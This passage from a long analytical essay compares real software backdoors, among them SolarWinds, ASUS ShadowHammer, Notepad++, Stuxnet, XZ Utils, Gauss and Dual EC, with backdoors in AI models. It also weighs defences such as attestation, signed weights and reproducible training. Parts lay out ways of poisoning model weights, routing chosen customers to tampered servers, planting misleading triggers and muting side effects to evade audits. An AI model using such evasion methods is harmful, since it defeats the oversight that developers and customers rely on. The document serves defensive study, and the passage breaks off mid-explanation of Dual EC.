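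The US government's own detection system, Einstein, did not help. According to NPR, it recognised only known threats and did not scan software updates.

These cases allow a rough check on the earlier example, in which each victim had a 1% chance of noticing an attack. One of about 100 exploited organisations traced the intrusion to its source, which also suggests about 1%. This estimate rests on a single discovery, so the true figure could plausibly be anywhere from about 0.03% to 5%. Even at 0.03%, the hackers would have had a roughly 99% chance of being discovered if they had exploited 17,000 organisations. These calculations treat the victims as independent and equally vigilant, which they were not. The hackers might have gone undetected for longer if they had attacked the same number of victims but left out a firm that specialises in investigating break-ins.

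### Searching old logs

FireEye published its findings on 13 December 2020, along with indicators of compromise such as file fingerprints and the internet domain that SUNBURST contacted. Other organisations no longer had to discover the backdoor themselves, because they could check whether they had installed one of the listed files and then search their old DNS records for the domain. Those records could also show whether a reply had directed the backdoor to a second server, which distinguished the customers the hackers had chosen to target from those they had only infected.

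Microsoft searched its own stored data in much the same way. It found a few cases in May and June where traffic to other, legitimate-looking domains soon followed the first lookup, and it examined those machines closely. By comparing many customers' records, it could reconstruct the step from the first stage to the second, which the hackers had tried to hide from each victim.

The search worked because the hackers had sent everyone the same first stage. They varied the second stage from machine to machine, so the published indicators were much better at finding the recipients than at finding everything the hackers did afterwards. According to Mandia, the hackers soon stole the means to log in as real employees, and then the only sign of them might be a login that looked normal.

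Old records also help only organisations that have kept them. A company that stored its logs for 90 days could look back only to mid-September, four months after the hackers had started working in the chosen networks. GAO found that uneven record-keeping limited the evidence federal agencies could collect. Six agencies said they could not generate and keep enough data to determine what had happened on their networks, according to a passage from the full report quoted by the House Oversight Committee Democrats (2022). The report also warned that the hackers might still have undiscovered access.

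A record of an AI model's past prompts and answers is the equivalent of an old DNS log. If someone discovers a backdoor's trigger, the operator can search the record for it and see which customers it affected. An operator who has kept the old weights can also rerun past prompts on them. The privacy that customers ask for also protects an attacker, because both checks are harder when the operator deletes conversations after a few weeks or promises not to store them.

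### ASUS: a target list inside the program

The hackers behind the Orion backdoor chose their targets on their own server, after each infected computer had identified itself, and the backdoor contained no list of the organisations they wanted. In an earlier attack, known as ShadowHammer, the program itself contained the list of targets.

Between June and November 2018, attackers distributed a backdoored version of ASUS Live Update, the preinstalled program that updates software on ASUS computers. The malicious files came from ASUS's update servers and carried valid ASUS signatures. The security firm Kaspersky found that more than 57,000 of its customers had installed the backdoored version, and estimated that the total might exceed a million.

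The backdoor did very little on almost all of these computers. Every network adapter has an identifying number, called a MAC address, and the backdoor compared the computer's address with a built-in list. If it found a match, it downloaded a second program from the attackers' server; otherwise it stayed inactive. Kaspersky extracted more than 600 target addresses from over 200 samples of the malicious program. If a million computers received the file, that is fewer than one target for every 1,600 computers.

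The attackers had tried to protect the list by storing only a hash of each MAC address, a scrambled value that nobody can directly reverse. But anyone can hash every possible address and look for matches. The first half of a MAC address identifies the manufacturer, which leaves about 16.8 million possibilities per prefix, and a computer can try those very quickly. Other researchers soon recovered most of the addresses this way, and Kaspersky published a tool that let people check whether their computer was a target.

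Kaspersky discovered the attack in January 2019 with a new method of searching for suspicious code hidden inside legitimate programs, so no victim had to notice any harm. The same kind of evidence was on every recipient's machine, including the hundreds of thousands that didn't interest the attackers, and a security company could find it on any of them.

However, the attackers had shut down their server by November 2018, and Kaspersky never obtained the second program. Kaspersky could tell from the files whom the attackers were targeting, but without that program it couldn't tell what they intended to do.

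### Notepad++: a choice made on the server

Notepad++ is a free text editor popular with programmers. To install an update, its updater requested the address of the newest version from the project's website, then downloaded the installer and ran it. From June 2025, attackers who had hacked the company that hosted the website intercepted some of these requests. They sent chosen users to a malicious installer on their own server, while everyone else received the normal file.

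The attackers left the program's source code and official installer unchanged, so a researcher could have downloaded Notepad++ every day and examined each copy without finding anything, unless the attackers had targeted that researcher. Kaspersky later found about a dozen affected machines among its customers, in countries including Vietnam, El Salvador, Australia and the Philippines. Nobody outside the operation knows the full number, because the victims had no file in common that could be used to count them.

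Victims again raised the suspicion. In December 2025, the security researcher Kevin Beaumont reported that several organisations with interests in East Asia had had break-ins that seemed to start with Notepad++. Don Ho, the program's developer, published an account of the hijacking in February 2026. According to the hosting company, the attackers lost direct access to its server in September 2025 but kept passwords that could have let them redirect users until 2 December. The security firm Rapid7 attributed the operation to Lotus Blossom, a Chinese hacking group. Rapid7 and Kaspersky published indicators of compromise that other users could search for on their own machines.

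The attack was possible because older versions of the updater did not properly check whether the installer was genuine. In December Ho released a version that verifies the installer's signature. That check would probably have stopped this attack, because the attackers did not have the project's signing key. It would not have stopped the SolarWinds or ASUS attacks, in which the malicious files carried valid signatures.

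### Serving a different model to chosen customers

A backdoor trained into a model's weights resembles the ASUS case because the trigger is in the files that every customer uses. An auditor with those files can in principle find the trigger, however rarely it activates, and can keep a copy of the files to examine again when better methods appear.

But Kaspersky's analysts had an easier job than the auditor would, because they could read the program and see that it compared MAC addresses with a list. The auditor cannot read a model's weights that way and may not know what form the trigger takes.

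An attacker who controls the computers that run the model can avoid this search by copying the Notepad++ attack. Most customers use large models over the internet, and each request carries an account name. The attacker could send requests from one company's account to a server with tampered weights and handle every other request normally. Even a thorough audit of the official weights would find nothing, because those weights would be clean. Black-box tests would also miss the tampering if the testers used their own accounts.

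The victim of such an attack would receive only text from the hosted model, and so would have less evidence than the victims of the Notepad++ hijack, who had a malicious installer on their disks for investigators to examine. The operator's staff might not find irregular routing suspicious, since companies often run several versions of a model at once to test changes or save money.

The attacker no longer needs a trigger, because the routing decides who is affected. The tampered model also never has to pass the developer's tests, so the attacker may be tempted to make it act more often or more crudely, which would make it easier for the victim to notice. A suspicious customer could send the same questions to its own service and to a trusted copy of the official model, and compare the answers. This could expose a crude substitution, but if the attacker had only slightly altered the official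 weights, most answers would be nearly the same and the customer might need to ask very many questions to detect the change.

### Signed weights and attestation

The basic defence against swapped weights is to compare checksums. With signed weights, the developer also signs the approved checksum with a secret key. A server can then confirm that it received the weights the developer approved, even if an attacker can write to the company's storage.

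The server has to run this check as it loads the weights. The SolarWinds attackers altered source files only during each build and then restored them, so only the build software read the altered version. An attacker could similarly load tampered weights onto a server and then put the official files back on its disk. A nightly check of the disk would pass while the server went on using the tampered copy. The attacker must also not be able to alter the software that performs the check.

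Remote attestation is meant to provide that assurance. A specially designed chip computes a checksum of the software that a server starts and signs the result with a key that the manufacturer built into the chip. If that software also computes a checksum of the weights before loading them, the customer, or a program acting for the customer, can compare both checksums in the signed report with the expected values before sending any work.

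The customer must verify the server that answers its own requests. Otherwise an operator could attest 99 honest servers and send the targeted company's requests to a hundredth that was not attested. The customer should also encrypt its requests so that only the attested server can read them, which prevents an attacker from changing them in transit. The expected checksum must come from a source the attacker cannot change for one customer alone, such as a public list that the auditor and all customers can see.

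The table applies these defences to five kinds of tampering.

| What the attacker does | Audit of the official weights | Signature check on the server | Attestation to the customer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Poisons the training data | May find the backdoor | No help | No help |
| Replaces the weight files in storage | No help | Catches it if the server checks as it loads | Catches it |
| Routes chosen customers to a server with other weights | No help | Catches it only if that server also runs the check | Catches it if customers verify their own connection |
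| Adds hidden instructions to chosen customers' prompts | No help | No help | Catches it only if the measurement covers the software that prepares prompts |
| Signs tampered weights with a stolen key | No help unless the auditor receives those weights | No help | Catches it if the checksum is missing from the public list |

Attestation is most useful when combined with an audit. An auditor can examine one set of weights and publish its checksum, and customers can then confirm that they are using the same model. Attackers targeting one company would have to put the backdoor into the weights that everyone shares, as the ASUS attackers did with their list, and an auditor would have a chance of finding it. They could avoid this only by finding a flaw in the chip or the measured software, so attestation makes a selective swap harder but does not rule it out.

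None of this helps if the tampering happened before the developer approved the weights, just as SUNBURST was already in the update when SolarWinds signed it. SolarWinds now builds each product in three separate environments, each with different login details, and compares the results. An attacker would have to make the same change in all three without being noticed.

AI developers cannot easily copy this remedy. Rebuilding a program takes minutes or hours, but retraining a leading model would take months and cost a great deal of money. Two untampered training runs on the same data would probably not produce identical weights, because the chips may add long series of numbers in a slightly different order each time, and the small rounding differences grow as training goes on. A mismatch would therefore not be evidence of tampering. Developers can still repeat short stretches of training from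 saved checkpoints and check whether the results are close enough to the originals, but they also need trustworthy records of the training data, since repeating a step with poisoned data would only reproduce the backdoor.

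## Stuxnet and the cost of giving up stealth

Stuxnet was malware that the United States and Israel created to damage the centrifuges at Natanz, an Iranian plant that enriches uranium. A copy of the earliest known version sat on a public malware-scanning website for about five years before anyone understood what it was. Later versions spread to about 100,000 computers, and a security company found them within a year.

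A centrifuge enriches uranium by spinning uranium gas at very high speed. The centrifuges at Natanz were connected in groups of 164, called cascades, and the gas passed through 15 stages in each. Small industrial computers called controllers operated the valves and motors. Engineers programmed the controllers with Siemens' Step 7 software on Windows computers, so malware on one of those computers could change a controller's instructions.

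### Recognising one plant

McDonald, O Murchu and colleagues, in *Stuxnet 0.5*, a report from the security firm Symantec, describe how the early version identified its target. It read the labels that engineers had given to each valve and sensor in a Step 7 project. A valve might be labelled PV-A21-8-160, for module A21, cascade 8 and centrifuge 160. The labels had to fit a particular layout:

- The module's name was between A21 and A28, a range that includes the known module names at Natanz.
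- The module had no more than 18 cascades.
- Each cascade had up to 15 stages, with a set maximum number of centrifuges in each, such as two in the first stage and 24 in the tenth.
- The centrifuge numbers fitted a cascade of 164.

The malware then scored the cascades by their equipment and selected the best six. It waited, typically for about 30 days, until the cascades had been running steadily, then closed valves on 110 of the 164 centrifuges in each selected cascade. Gas kept flowing in but could not get out, so the pressure rose. Within a few hours, the malware reset itself and began waiting again.

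In *Basic Attack Strategy of Stuxnet 0.5 rev. 1* (2013), the Institute for Science and International Security, a US research group, suggested that attacking only a third of the cascades could damage many centrifuges without making the operators suspicious.

### What the operators saw

Before closing any valves, the malware recorded 21 seconds of normal sensor readings. During the attack, it replayed them in a loop to the control-room screens and the plant's automatic alarms. *To Kill a Centrifuge* (Langner, 2013) adds that the malware probably changed the calibration of the pressure sensors, so that the valves meant to release excess pressure stayed shut.

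The operators were monitoring the plant, but all their readings passed through the controller the attackers had taken over. A gauge with its own display would have shown the pressure rising. Someone who monitors an AI model by reading its reasoning has a similar problem, because the model under suspicion produces the evidence.

Inspecting the controller would not have helped much either. According to Symantec's *Stuxnet Dossier*, which covers the later versions, an engineer who used an infected computer to read an altered part of the controller's program saw a clean copy. An auditor who examines a model's weights with software the attacker controls could be misled in the same way.

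### The later versions

The versions that appeared from June 2009 attacked the centrifuges' motors. They looked for at least 33 frequency converters, devices that set a motor's speed, from either of two manufacturers. After about 13 days of normal running, the malware raised the speed from the usual 63,000 revolutions per minute to 84,600 for fifteen minutes. About 27 days later, it spent fifty minutes slowing the motors almost to a stop and speeding them up again. A rotor vibrates as it passes through certain speeds, and the vibration can break it.

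| | Early version | Later versions |
|---|---|---|
| First known date | November 2007 | June 2009 |
| How it spread | Infected Step 7 project files | Project files, USB sticks, shared folders and flaws in Windows |
| Unknown Windows flaws used | None | Four in the 2010 versions |
| What it changed | Gas pressure | Rotor speed |
| Conditions for acting | Matching labels and a long list of plant conditions | Matching converters running at normal speed for long enough |

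Both attacks could in principle recur about once a month. But Langner thinks the early version's combination of conditions may have occurred very rarely, while the later trigger was much simpler to satisfy.

Symantec and Langner disagree about how the later versions deceived the operators. Symantec's dossier says these versions recorded the normal motor frequencies and played them back. Langner calls this a common misconception and says that only the pressure attack replayed recorded signals. He says the later versions suspended the controller's normal program, which left the speeds stored in its memory at their last normal values. The screens would have looked normal either way. But an engineer using diagnostic tools could have noticed that the program had stopped, and anyone in the hall without ear protection might have heard 164 centrifuges slow down together.

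### Why the attackers gave up concealment

One likely reason is that the attackers had lost their access to the plant. The early version could reach a new computer only if someone brought an infected project file to it. Zetter, in *Experts Confirm the Fast16 Malware Was Sabotaging Nuclear Weapons Tests*, reports that a Dutch mole installed this version in Iran in autumn 2007. Later versions could copy themselves, and Langner infers from this that the attackers no longer had direct access to the right people or equipment. They instead infected organisations with a presence in Iran, and Langner thinks contractors then carried the malware into the plant.

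The early attack may also have stopped working. It depended on so many details that a small change at the plant could disable it, and Iran later changed the number of centrifuges and stages in a cascade. McDonald and colleagues think the change of strategy suggests that the early version had not fully met the attackers' goals, though they do not know whether it succeeded. If it failed, the attackers lost little by replacing it, which fits Axelrod and Iliev's rule that a resource is worth saving only for its future value.

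More speculatively, Langner also suggests that wider spread could have helped the attackers find secret nuclear sites, since infected computers reported back to them. He thinks they may also have seen some benefit in being caught, because discovery would show the world what American cyber weapons could do. He cites as evidence that the later versions were careless and that officials afterwards boasted to the *New York Times*, but officials might have boasted even if they had hoped to keep the operation secret.

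The attackers still limited Stuxnet's spread in some ways. A copy on a USB stick deleted itself after its third infection, and the malware never searched for random addresses on the internet.

### Discovery

Malfunctioning computers in Iran exposed the operation. Zetter reports that the malware had spread beyond Natanz and was making computers crash. VirusBlokAda, a little-known Belarusian antivirus company, reported the malware on 17 June 2010. By the end of September, Symantec had counted about 100,000 infected computers in more than 155 countries, about 60% of them in Iran.

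In Langner's view, contractors carried Stuxnet from Natanz to their other clients on laptops, and remote connections between company networks took it abroad. Langner rejects the popular story that a programming error let it escape when an engineer connected a laptop to an infected controller, because an infected controller held only the part of Stuxnet that did the sabotage, not the part that infected computers.

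Each copy of Stuxnet kept a record of the computers it had passed through. Symantec used these records to trace 12,000 infections back to ten initial ones at five organisations.

Stuxnet still sabotaged only equipment that matched its trigger. But far more computers now carried it, and it could cause a crash or attract an analyst's attention on any of them. Similarly, if a backdoor makes an AI model slightly worse at ordinary work, any customer might notice, even one who never activates it.

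When Stuxnet was discovered, the attackers lost some of their tools as well as their secrecy. Within seven weeks, the company that issued the two stolen digital certificates revoked them, and Microsoft fixed the flaw that let the malware spread by USB stick. The attackers also had no way to switch off the code on controllers they had already infected.

The early version might have stayed unknown if later versions hadn't given Symantec the clues to recognise it. Someone uploaded a copy to the scanning website in 2007, but no antivirus company understood it at the time. Langner notes that it looked much like an ordinary or pirated Siemens project. Similarly, every researcher could have a copy of a backdoored model's published weights without any of them finding the backdoor.

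### How much damage it did

Estimates of the damage rest on indirect evidence. The Institute for Science and International Security's *Did Stuxnet Take Out 1000 Centrifuges at the Natanz Enrichment Plant* explains why this was hard to determine. Iran's centrifuges failed at rates of up to 10% a year, so a plant running 4,000 could lose about 400 a year without sabotage, and operators replaced broken machines quickly. Output of enriched uranium also rose between November 2009 and February 2010, which would have hidden any losses, though it remained far below what the machines were designed to produce.

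Langner estimated that Stuxnet set Iran's programme back by two years. That figure is uncertain because, as Langner concedes, nobody outside Iran knows how many controllers were infected, and the problems at Natanz in 2009 could have had another cause.

Langner argues that Stuxnet's attackers wanted limited damage, although some commentators thought it had failed because it destroyed so few centrifuges. In the summer of 2010 Iran had about 4,000 centrifuges running and another 5,000 in storage, so destroying every working machine at once would not have delayed Iran longer than limited damage did. Frequent unexplained breakages would also make the engineers doubt their own competence.

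The code partly supports this argument. The early version closely monitored the pressure and the state of the centrifuges, apparently so that it could stop before causing a catastrophe. Later versions left the plant's protection system running, although the attackers already had code that could have disabled it. But McDonald and colleagues think the early attack was meant to raise the pressure to five times its normal level, which could have caused serious damage and even turned the gas solid. The attack's modest results are consistent with either view.

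### The trigger as evidence

A narrow trigger describes the intended victim to anyone who can read it, as the ASUS target list did. Investigators needed time to interpret Stuxnet's trigger. The summary of Symantec's dossier suggests the target might be a gas pipeline or power plant. The frequency converters were a better clue, because their identification numbers belonged to one manufacturer in Tehran and another in Finland.

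Later versions of Stuxnet still contained the code for the pressure attack, although the attackers had disabled it. The code was written for six groups of 164 devices, each divided into 15 clusters of particular sizes, which was how Natanz arranged its centrifuges. Langner considers this by far the best forensic evidence of the target, and recalls in a summary of the analysis that for months nobody wanted to believe it.

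Identifying the target pointed to governments that wanted to stop Iran's nuclear programme, but there were several. The code narrowed the list because its writers knew details of the plant that few outsiders could have learned. Langner also thinks they must have tested it on a working cascade with real uranium gas, which would be beyond criminals or terrorists. More direct evidence came in 2012, when American officials described the operation to the *New York Times*.

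Fast16, a sabotage program from about 2005 that researchers deciphered only in 2026, had a less specific trigger. It falsified the results of engineering software that people also use to simulate car crashes. Symantec's *Fast16* explains that the program acted only when the density of the simulated material passed 30 grams per cubic centimetre, which uranium reaches only under the kind of compression that sets off a nuclear weapon. Researchers could tell from this what work the attackers wanted to disrupt, but not in which country. David Albright, the physicist who runs the Institute for Science and International Security, told Zetter that the timing and the focus on uranium pointed to Iran but did not rule out North Korea or possibly Syria.

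Attackers can also try to keep investigators from reading a trigger. The makers of the Gauss malware did this by encrypting its payload so that only the intended computer could unlock it.

### When a model's trigger would identify a beneficiary

Stuxnet's trigger is good evidence of its target because the attack's instructions were written for a cascade of 164 centrifuges and would have been useless in a different kind of plant. If the attackers had disguised the trigger by describing another plant, they would have missed their target. A language model's trigger can be far more arbitrary. If it is a meaningless string of characters, investigators who find it learn nothing about who planted it.

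A trigger that describes the victim, such as the company name that activates the tampered coding assistant, is more informative. It points more strongly to a culprit when fewer people would gain from the attack. Sabotaging a company with only one serious rival casts suspicion on that rival, but weakening a bank's software could help thousands of thieves. A trigger based on private information narrows the list of suspects further. If it is the secret name of an unreleased product, the attacker probably had a source inside the company.

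However, an attacker could plant a misleading trigger fairly easily, because poisoned training examples are about as easy to make whichever name they contain. A politician's opponents could train a model to favour that politician, then make sure someone discovered the backdoor. Suppose investigators initially think the politician's supporters are ten times as likely as the opponents to have tampered with the model. If both groups would have chosen the same trigger, finding it leaves the odds at ten to one. To change those odds, investigators would need evidence of something that one group was more likely to have done, such as making the backdoor suspiciously easy to find.

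Misleading investigators is harder when the attacker also needs the backdoor to work. If the trigger contained a different company's name instead, the backdoor wouldn't activate against the real target. The attacker could make either name activate the backdoor, or plant a second, cruder backdoor for auditors to find first, but both options give defenders more to discover.

The effects of a backdoor may therefore be better evidence of who planted it than its trigger. If a model's secret loyalty has brought someone large gains for years, a frame-up is less plausible, because the person's enemies would have had to provide those gains. To check for such gains, investigators would need records of what the model did for its users. They would also want to know who supplied the poisoned data, which they cannot learn from the trigger alone.

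## XZ Utils and the half-second delay

XZ Utils is a free set of compression tools that Linux distributions use to unpack software. In February 2024, one of its maintainers released a version containing a backdoor that would have let an attacker run any command on many Linux servers without logging in. Andres Freund, a Microsoft engineer who works on the PostgreSQL database, found the backdoor less than five weeks later while looking into wasted processor time. He announced it in *backdoor in upstream xz/liblzma leading to ssh server compromise* (2024), a message to the public mailing list oss-security.

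### Earning a maintainer's trust

In *Timeline of the xz open source attack* (2024), the programmer Russ Cox reconstructed the approach from public emails and code changes. Someone using the name Jia Tan sent the project a small, harmless improvement in October 2021 and kept sending more. Lasse Collin, the sole maintainer, ran XZ as an unpaid hobby and was slow to respond.

From April 2022, two other people complained by email about the delays and urged Collin to hand over the project. Collin answered that long-term mental health problems had limited the work, and that Jia Tan might take a bigger role. The complainers' email addresses appeared almost nowhere else online, even in leaked data, and Cox thinks the two were probably fake identities created to pressure Collin. By the end of 2022 Jia Tan could change the code directly, and they published their first official release in March 2023.

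That month Jia Tan also arranged to receive bug reports from OSS-Fuzz, a Google service that tests open-source programs with automatically generated inputs. In June, another unknown contributor added a feature that the backdoor would later use to start early, and in July Jia Tan switched that feature off in Google's tests. Each change had a plausible innocent explanation.

The approach took more than two years, but it gave the attacker the authority to publish and sign official releases. The SolarWinds hackers had to tamper with someone else's build to get their code into official releases.

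### Code that was only in the release

XZ's source code is in a public repository that records every change, but many Linux distributions built XZ from a release archive that the maintainer prepared separately. Such archives normally contain extra generated files. The attacker split the backdoor between the repository and the archive.

The malicious program was in the repository, disguised as two compressed test files. A compression project needs many odd or damaged test files, and nobody can review them by reading. Only the release archive contained the altered build script that used these two. When a distribution built XZ from the archive, the script extracted the malicious program and added it to liblzma, XZ's code library. Anyone who built from the repository got a clean copy.

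The backdoor targeted SSH, the standard way to log in to a server remotely. SSH's server program, sshd, does not use liblzma directly. But Debian, Fedora and some other distributions had modified sshd to work with another part of the system, which did load liblzma. As a result, code from a compression library ran inside sshd.

Freund found that the backdoor installed itself only on one common type of 64-bit Linux system, and only when someone was building a package in Debian or RPM format, which the targeted distributions use. Once installed, it acted only if the program's path was /usr/sbin/sshd and certain debugging settings were off. When Freund first started sshd by hand, the slowdown disappeared.

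Even on a server that met every condition, only the attacker could use the backdoor. The attacker had to hide a command inside a public key offered at login and sign it with a private key that nobody else had. Kaspersky explains in Securelist's *XZ backdoor* that the signed data also included the server's fingerprint, so a researcher who recorded a command could not replay it on another server. If the signature was wrong, sshd carried on as usual. In an analysis that Patrakov (2024) reposted to oss-security, the cryptographer Filippo Valsorda concluded that nobody could write a reliable network scanner for the backdoor unless the backdoor had a bug.

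### How Freund noticed

In a comment on LWN's *A backdoor in xz* (2024), Freund described running very fine speed tests that needed an otherwise idle machine. But sshd was using a surprising amount of processor time on login attempts that failed immediately because of wrong usernames. This differs slightly from the common account, in which Freund noticed slow logins. A profiler, a tool that shows where a program spends its time, pointed to code in liblzma that it could not match to any named function. That made Freund suspicious, and Freund then remembered that Valgrind, a program that checks for memory errors, had reported errors during automated tests of PostgreSQL a few weeks earlier.

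Freund found that a failed login took 0.299 seconds without the backdoor and 0.807 seconds with it. The extra time came from the backdoor's setup. According to Cox's *The xz attack shell script*, the backdoor searched the program's tables for a function that checks login keys and replaced that function with its own. The search was slow. Although the backdoor's trigger was very narrow, the search ran on every affected server whenever sshd started under the right conditions, even if the attacker never connected.

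### Luck, and what made it useful

Freund wrote that the discovery "really required a lot of coincidences". He happened to be using a pre-release version of Debian, to need a quiet machine, and to remember an old error message, and the attacker happened to have written slow code. In *Could the XZ backdoor have been detected*, the Debian developer Otto Kekalainen judges that the backdoor would probably have stayed hidden for months or years without the delay.

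But other people had already seen one of the symptoms, Valgrind errors that appeared in Red Hat's distributions on 4 March. The project's explanation of the errors came from the attacker, Jia Tan, who published a false fix on 8 March and made the real repair the next day by replacing the two test files, supposedly to make them easier to reproduce. Cox calls the false fix an effective misdirection.

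Freund belonged to neither XZ nor OpenSSH, the project that makes sshd. But the code was open, so Freund could trace the delay from sshd into liblzma and then compare the release archive with the repository, without asking either project. An unaffected version provided a baseline of 0.299 seconds. Freund was also free to spend time investigating a half-second delay in somebody else's software. If the product had been closed, the same coincidences might have led Freund only to file a support request.

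The backdoor might also have become useless before anyone found it. On 29 February, a developer proposed a change that would have stopped sshd from loading liblzma, and the systemd project accepted it on 5 March. The security researcher Kevin Beaumont speculated that the attacker knew the change was coming and hurried. That would fit Maschmeyer's argument that haste causes mistakes, but there is no direct evidence for Beaumont's theory.

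### Comparing and rebuilding

Comparing the archive with the repository would have revealed the altered script, but also a great many harmless differences. In a later, clean release of XZ, the archive contained a 26,434-line configuration script and a 17,392-line change log that were not in the repository. Kekalainen concludes that a careful packager could not reasonably have spotted the malicious lines. One small clue was the altered script's version number, which was 30 instead of the genuine script's 3.

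Comparing the built programs avoids most of this noise. If the extra files are harmless, building from the archive and building from the repository should produce the same program. This comparison requires a reproducible build, which gives a bit-for-bit identical result every time. XZ's build was reproducible, and one of Jia Tan's first contributions had fixed an apparent problem with its reproducibility.

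Malka (2025), in *How NixOS and reproducible builds could have detected the xz backdoor*, tried the comparison on the backdoored version. At first the two copies of liblzma were identical. The malicious script had done nothing because NixOS, the distribution Malka works on, does not build Debian or RPM packages. After Malka set the variable that marks an RPM build, the copy from the archive was 48 kilobytes larger and contained extra functions. The method therefore works only if the build meets the conditions the attacker chose.

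Rebuilding also fails if both builds start from compromised source. Some Debian developers wanted to build packages directly from repositories, but this was uncommon. *On the critical path to implant backdoors* (2024) found that only 10 of about 61 important Debian packages used the automatically generated copy of the repository. In *Validating tarballs against git repositories* (2024), an exchange on a Debian mailing list, Vincent Bernat objected that the attacker would then have put the script in the repository too. He is probably right, though more people might have seen it there.

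Other defences don't depend on a clean copy. *Build Code is Still Code* (2026) proposes isolating the stages of a build so that the compiler cannot use test files, which would have kept the malicious program out of liblzma. *Not In My Git Yard* (Kokkonis, Marcozzi and Zacchiroli, 2026) describes Lily, a tool that runs the old and new versions of a program on many generated inputs. It raises an alarm when the new version responds to an input in a way that is unusual for that version and absent from the old one. In ten-minute trials it caught 83% of backdoored releases on average, with a false positive rate of 4.3%.

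Lily would probably have missed the XZ backdoor. Kokkonis and colleagues name three real attacks they think Lily would have stopped, and XZ is not one of them. Generated inputs would almost never contain the attacker's signature. The slow preparation ran every time sshd started, so Lily would have treated it as normal for the new version.

### Rebuilding a model

A model's weights correspond to the finished program, and its training data and training code correspond to the source. Nobody can compare the two by reading them, so the only equivalent of Malka's test is to train the model again. Even if a developer could afford that, the new weights would probably not match the originals, because rounding can make a sum depend on the order of addition. If a computer keeps three digits, 100 + 0.4 rounds to 100, and adding another 0.4 still gives 100. If it adds the two small numbers first, it gets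 100.8, which rounds to 101. Different chips add in different orders, and *Hawkeye* (2026) notes that the details of the hardware and software are often not fully known.

Mismatches can also arise because chips differ in how they generate random numbers and treat values very close to zero, and because changing the number of chips can change the order of the training data. *Reproducibility is the New Copyleft* (2026) cites the US Software Engineering Institute's view that people exaggerate the problem, since careful engineering can remove most of the randomness. Such engineering helps a developer repeat its own run on the same equipment, but it helps an outside auditor much less because exact agreement is not generally guaranteed between different chips or software versions.

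In *OPEN-1B*, Donaghy, Wilcox and colleagues (2026) removed these differences for a 1.6-billion-parameter model. Their software does every calculation in a fixed order on every supported chip. They published the pre-training data, regular checkpoints and a fingerprint of each training step. An auditor can repeat a step on an ordinary computer by doing each chip's share of the work in turn, and should get exactly the same result. Repeating the whole run on one machine would take too long, so the researchers want many auditors to divide up the steps.

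If the developer had secretly added poisoned documents, the affected steps would not match. But poisoned documents in the published data would still pass the audit, much as XZ's test files sat in the public repository without arousing suspicion. The audit covers only pre-training, so a backdoor added in post-training would need a separate check.

Exact reproducibility made training about five times slower than well-optimised standard software. *Verde* (2025), which introduced an earlier version of the same approach, measured an overhead of only about 60% on a single chip, so the overhead depends heavily on the equipment and on what the method is compared with. A developer of a leading model would be unlikely to accept a fivefold increase in training time.

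*Training Witnesses* (Liu and Sharma, 2026) describes a check that takes less computation. The system records fingerprints of the weights before and after every update, which are meant to expose changes made between updates. It also repeats a random sample of the updates to test whether they were recorded accurately. Training a model of 2 billion parameters took at most 1.19 times as long with this system. Someone who later discovers a poisoned document can also check whether a certified model was trained on it, much as SolarWinds customers searched old logs for a known domain.

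Random sampling is weakest against an attacker who cheats rarely. Suppose the system repeats 1% of updates. An attacker who spreads 250 poisoned documents over 250 updates has a 92% chance of being caught, but one who puts them all in a single update has only a 1% chance. They would fit easily, since one Open-1B update used 4.7 million tokens, more than ten times the combined length of the 250 documents in the experiment by Souly and colleagues. It is less clear whether a backdoor planted in one update would survive the rest of training. Liu and Sharma also have to assume that a dishonest developer cannot tamper with the checking program, which runs on the developer's own machines.

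### Would a backdoored model slow down?

A backdoor in a model doesn't have to cause a delay like the one in XZ. The XZ backdoor was extra code that took time to run, whereas a backdoor in a model's weights only changes the numbers the model multiplies and adds. In a standard design, producing each token takes the same amount of arithmetic whatever those numbers are, so a poisoned model can run just as fast as a clean one. A delay is more likely if the attacker adds something around the model, such as software that inspects each request and sends some elsewhere.

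Poisoned training could have other side effects, because the weights that store the backdoor are also used for ordinary tasks. The model might get slightly worse at some task, or respond oddly to inputs that resemble the trigger. But these effects may be too small for anyone to notice, and a careful attacker could measure them before release and train the model further to reduce them, much as Jia Tan fixed the Valgrind errors within five days.

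A small anomaly in an AI model would also be harder to pursue. Freund could time the same failed login with and without the backdoor, but a new version of a model answers many questions differently from the old one for harmless reasons. A customer who uses the model over the internet cannot trace an odd answer to its cause the way Freund traced the delay with a profiler. The developer's staff could compare the model with earlier checkpoints from the same training run, if they had time to investigate a small oddity that might well have a harmless cause.

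## Backdoors that testing cannot reveal: Gauss, Dual EC and proofs about neural networks

Gauss was spyware that Kaspersky found on computers in the Middle East in 2012. One of its modules, which travelled on USB sticks, carried an encrypted payload. Kaspersky's analysts had the whole program but could not decrypt the payload, so they asked for outside help in Securelist's *The Mystery of the Encrypted Gauss Payload*.

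Gauss carried an encrypted payload but not the key to decrypt it. On each computer it reached, it collected the names of program folders and the entries in the system's search path, and combined them in pairs. It hashed each pair 10,000 times and compared the result with a stored value. If they matched, Gauss made a key from the same pair, then decrypted the payload and ran it. On any other computer the payload stayed encrypted. Kaspersky could determine only that the target had a particular program installed, in a folder whose name began with a character from an extended set such as Arabic or Hebrew.

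The ASUS attackers had also stored their targets as hashes, but researchers could try every possible address, whereas the number of possible names has no fixed limit. Two unknown eight-letter names in a 28-letter alphabet make about 1.4 × 10²³ pairs. At 10,000 hashes per pair, a computer doing a hundred billion hashes a second would need about 450 million years to try them all. Guessing the names of real programs is much faster, but Kaspersky tried millions of them without success. Nobody seems to have published a decryption since.

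Even decrypting the payload might not identify the target. In Dark Reading's *Crypto Experts Called On To Crack Cyberspy Tool's Encryption*, Kaspersky's Roel Schouwenberg warned that someone who cracked the key would see the payload but probably not the configuration that unlocks it. The key is a hash, so it does not reveal the names used to compute it.

This secrecy made the attack less reliable, because the payload would never have run if the target had renamed the folder or removed the program. The encryption also did not hide the payload's presence, since anyone who examined the module could see an encrypted block with no innocent purpose.

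### Dual EC

The Dual EC random number generator was harder to suspect because every part of it was public. The US National Security Agency (NSA) wrote it, and NIST published it as a standard in 2006. Encryption software uses such generators to make keys, so anyone who can predict the numbers can work out the keys and read the traffic.

Dual EC works with points on an elliptic curve, meaning the points that satisfy a particular equation. There is a rule for adding two points to get a third, so multiplying a point by a whole number means adding together that many copies of it. A computer can do this quickly, but finding the number from the original point and the result is impractical on a large, well-chosen curve.

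The standard fixes two public points, *P* and *Q*. The generator keeps a secret number *s*, its state, and repeats two steps:

1. It outputs the x-coordinate of *sQ*, leaving out the first 16 bits.
2. It replaces *s* with the x-coordinate of *sP*.

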